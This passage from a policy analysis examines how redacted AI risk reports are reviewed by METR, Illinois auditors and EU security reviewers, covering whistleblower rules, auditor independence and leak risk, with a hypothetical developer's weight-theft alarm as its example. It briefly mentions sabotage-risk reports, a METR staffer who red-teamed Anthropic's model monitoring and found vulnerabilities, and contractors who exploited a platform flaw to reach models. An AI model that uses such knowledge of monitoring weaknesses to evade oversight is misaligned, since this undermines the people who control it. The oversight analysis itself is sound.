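| October 2025, sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Details of training, filtering of training data, differences between models and internal research | No, the redactions were about other subjects |
| March 2026, sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages | Only in passing |
| May 2026, risks from automated research | None | No |

These reviews are good evidence that an outsider can comment on redactions without revealing them, but they don't establish that Anthropic was right to redact what it did about its weights. METR judges whether a redaction is material by whether the hidden text bears on METR's disagreements with the report, so it could miss a hidden weakness in an area it hadn't questioned.

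### What METR could not check

METR had much better access than an ordinary reader. In 2026 its staff discussed the Opus 4.6 report with Anthropic in a shared document and a joint chat channel, and asked more than two dozen questions. METR still didn't judge whether the report should have included everything that Anthropic revealed only in private. An Illinois auditor would have the same difficulty with a test result that Fernhollow never put in its framework.

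A reviewer also has to take some things on trust. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into one model than another. METR wanted to check whether employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers would give matching accounts, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

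METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had initially told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning its models write out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

A reviewer who checks only the redacted passages can miss errors in the published text. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) involved no redactions, but METR received private details of a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic had written that none of them thought Claude Opus 4.6 met a certain threshold. METR reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

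Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews but didn't. The only edit METR reported was rewording one minor point to reveal less about differences between models. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders could have noticed if a review had not been published. METR wants to limit future company control to redactions.

Other developers have been able to avoid scrutiny more easily. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information. They could also redact that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers of such a report therefore can't infer much from a lack of complaints about redactions.

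Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires outside review of a report, but only when the report covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the redactions leave readers unable to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, or the trust that helps oversee the company, decide whether the redactions are that serious. Hiding six caveats about weight security might not be enough to require a review.

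The trust can also request a review itself, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time. The August report contains the six caveats, so reviewing it would have been a good opportunity to find out whether they hide alarm settings or serious weaknesses.

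### External security reviews under the EU code

Under Measure 7.4 of the EU code, a developer includes in its Model Report any available reports from the external security reviews covered by Appendix 4.5. The AI Office receives these reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

| | Illinois audit | EU external security review | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
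| What the reviewer examines | Compliance with the Act | The developer's security | The case made in a risk report |
| Who receives the full findings | The developer, and perhaps the state | The developer, and the AI Office if confidentiality obligations allow | Anthropic |
| What the public receives | A summary and a redacted report | No guaranteed copy of the review | METR's review, after Anthropic has checked it for secrets |
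| Does the reviewer judge the redactions? | Yes, as part of compliance | Not necessarily | Yes, if Anthropic asks |

The EU review matters more to someone worried about theft, because a security reviewer would try to find out whether Fernhollow's alarm works. An auditor in Illinois might confirm that Fernhollow describes the alarm truthfully even if the alarm is poor.

The EU system does less to build public trust, because readers can't see what a developer has left out of its public summary and the code doesn't require the security reviewer to tell them whether an omission was justified.

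A rule could improve on both systems by giving auditors the right of access they have in Illinois and requiring that the regulator receive unredacted material, regardless of any secrecy agreement between the developer and its reviewer.

### When an employee knows that a hidden passage is false

A reviewer who reads a redacted passage knows what it claims, but not necessarily whether the claim is true. Suppose Fernhollow's full framework states that the alarm covers every service that can reach the weights, and the company redacts that sentence. The auditor might agree that the redaction was necessary without knowing that the sentence was false. An engineer who maintains the backup service would know, because that service can reach the weights and the alarm doesn't cover it.

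The Illinois whistleblower rules probably protect that engineer. The engineer can go to the agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority over the matter, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that Fernhollow has broken the law. The ban on misleading statements also covers unpublished ones, so a false sentence that Fernhollow shows only to its auditor may violate it. A tip from the engineer would give the Attorney General the suspicion that investigators normally need before they can demand documents.

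The Act's whistleblower section doesn't list the auditor among the people an employee can safely speak to. Other laws may protect that conversation, but an employee shouldn't need a lawyer to find out whether they do. Legislators could easily add auditors to the list.

The public-records exemption also has a drafting error. It covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislators intended, but the error could still worry an employee whose report explains exactly how to get around an alarm.

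An employee may prefer to report a gap inside the company first, especially if it needs a quick repair. Large developers in Illinois must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. They must also share the reports at least every quarter with their directors and officers, except those accused of wrongdoing.

Anthropic's policy is to give at least 200 employees the full text of its Risk Reports, which makes it riskier for the company to hide a false statement in a redacted passage. The Illinois Act doesn't require developers to share the full text with staff, so engineers may never see what was redacted. An auditor could partly make up for this by interviewing engineers without their managers present, much as METR tried to do.

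METR also asked whether employees had reported problems connected with the 2025 report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks. That is mildly reassuring, but employees may stay silent because they are afraid or haven't read the passage.

### Who pays, who has the skills and who might leak

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient about redactions, particularly since so few companies need this kind of audit.

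Anthropic's policy addresses the problem more directly. The company aims to avoid reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies, and it excludes people with close personal ties to its staff. The trust must also approve its choice. Illinois could go further by choosing the auditors itself. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it could plausibly collect the auditors' fees in a similar way.

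Expertise may be a bigger problem than money. The Illinois auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the *safety* of frontier models. Anthropic looks for reviewers who know how to test models for dangerous capabilities. A reviewer could meet either standard without knowing how to protect a computing cluster from a foreign intelligence service. METR wrote that it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity, though it was discussing whether AI could automate research in those fields, not how companies guard their weights.

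Reviewers can still find weaknesses if they can test systems as well as read about them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own models and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. For weight security, the simplest approach is to have a security specialist work with the auditor. Anthropic's policy already lets the company divide a report among reviewers with different skills.

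Every additional reader is also someone a thief could bribe or hack. Suppose each person who reads the full text has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year:

| Employees who read the full text | Chance of a leak without auditors | Chance with three auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 18.4% |

Three auditors add about 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a leak, whether 200 employees or only five people already have the text. A company that shares the text with 200 employees would have a weak case for refusing outside review on the grounds that auditors might leak it. One that restricts it to five people would have a better case, since the auditors would increase a very small risk by more than half.

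Like a regulator that holds several companies' filings, an auditor who works for several developers would also be an unusually attractive target.

Redacted text could also leak from outside firms' computers. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to gain access to models including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks, though they didn't get the weights. Anthropic also traced the incidents it disclosed in July to a mistake in an outside company's test environment. None of these cases involved a reviewer leaking redacted text, but they are a good reason to keep the documents on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows.
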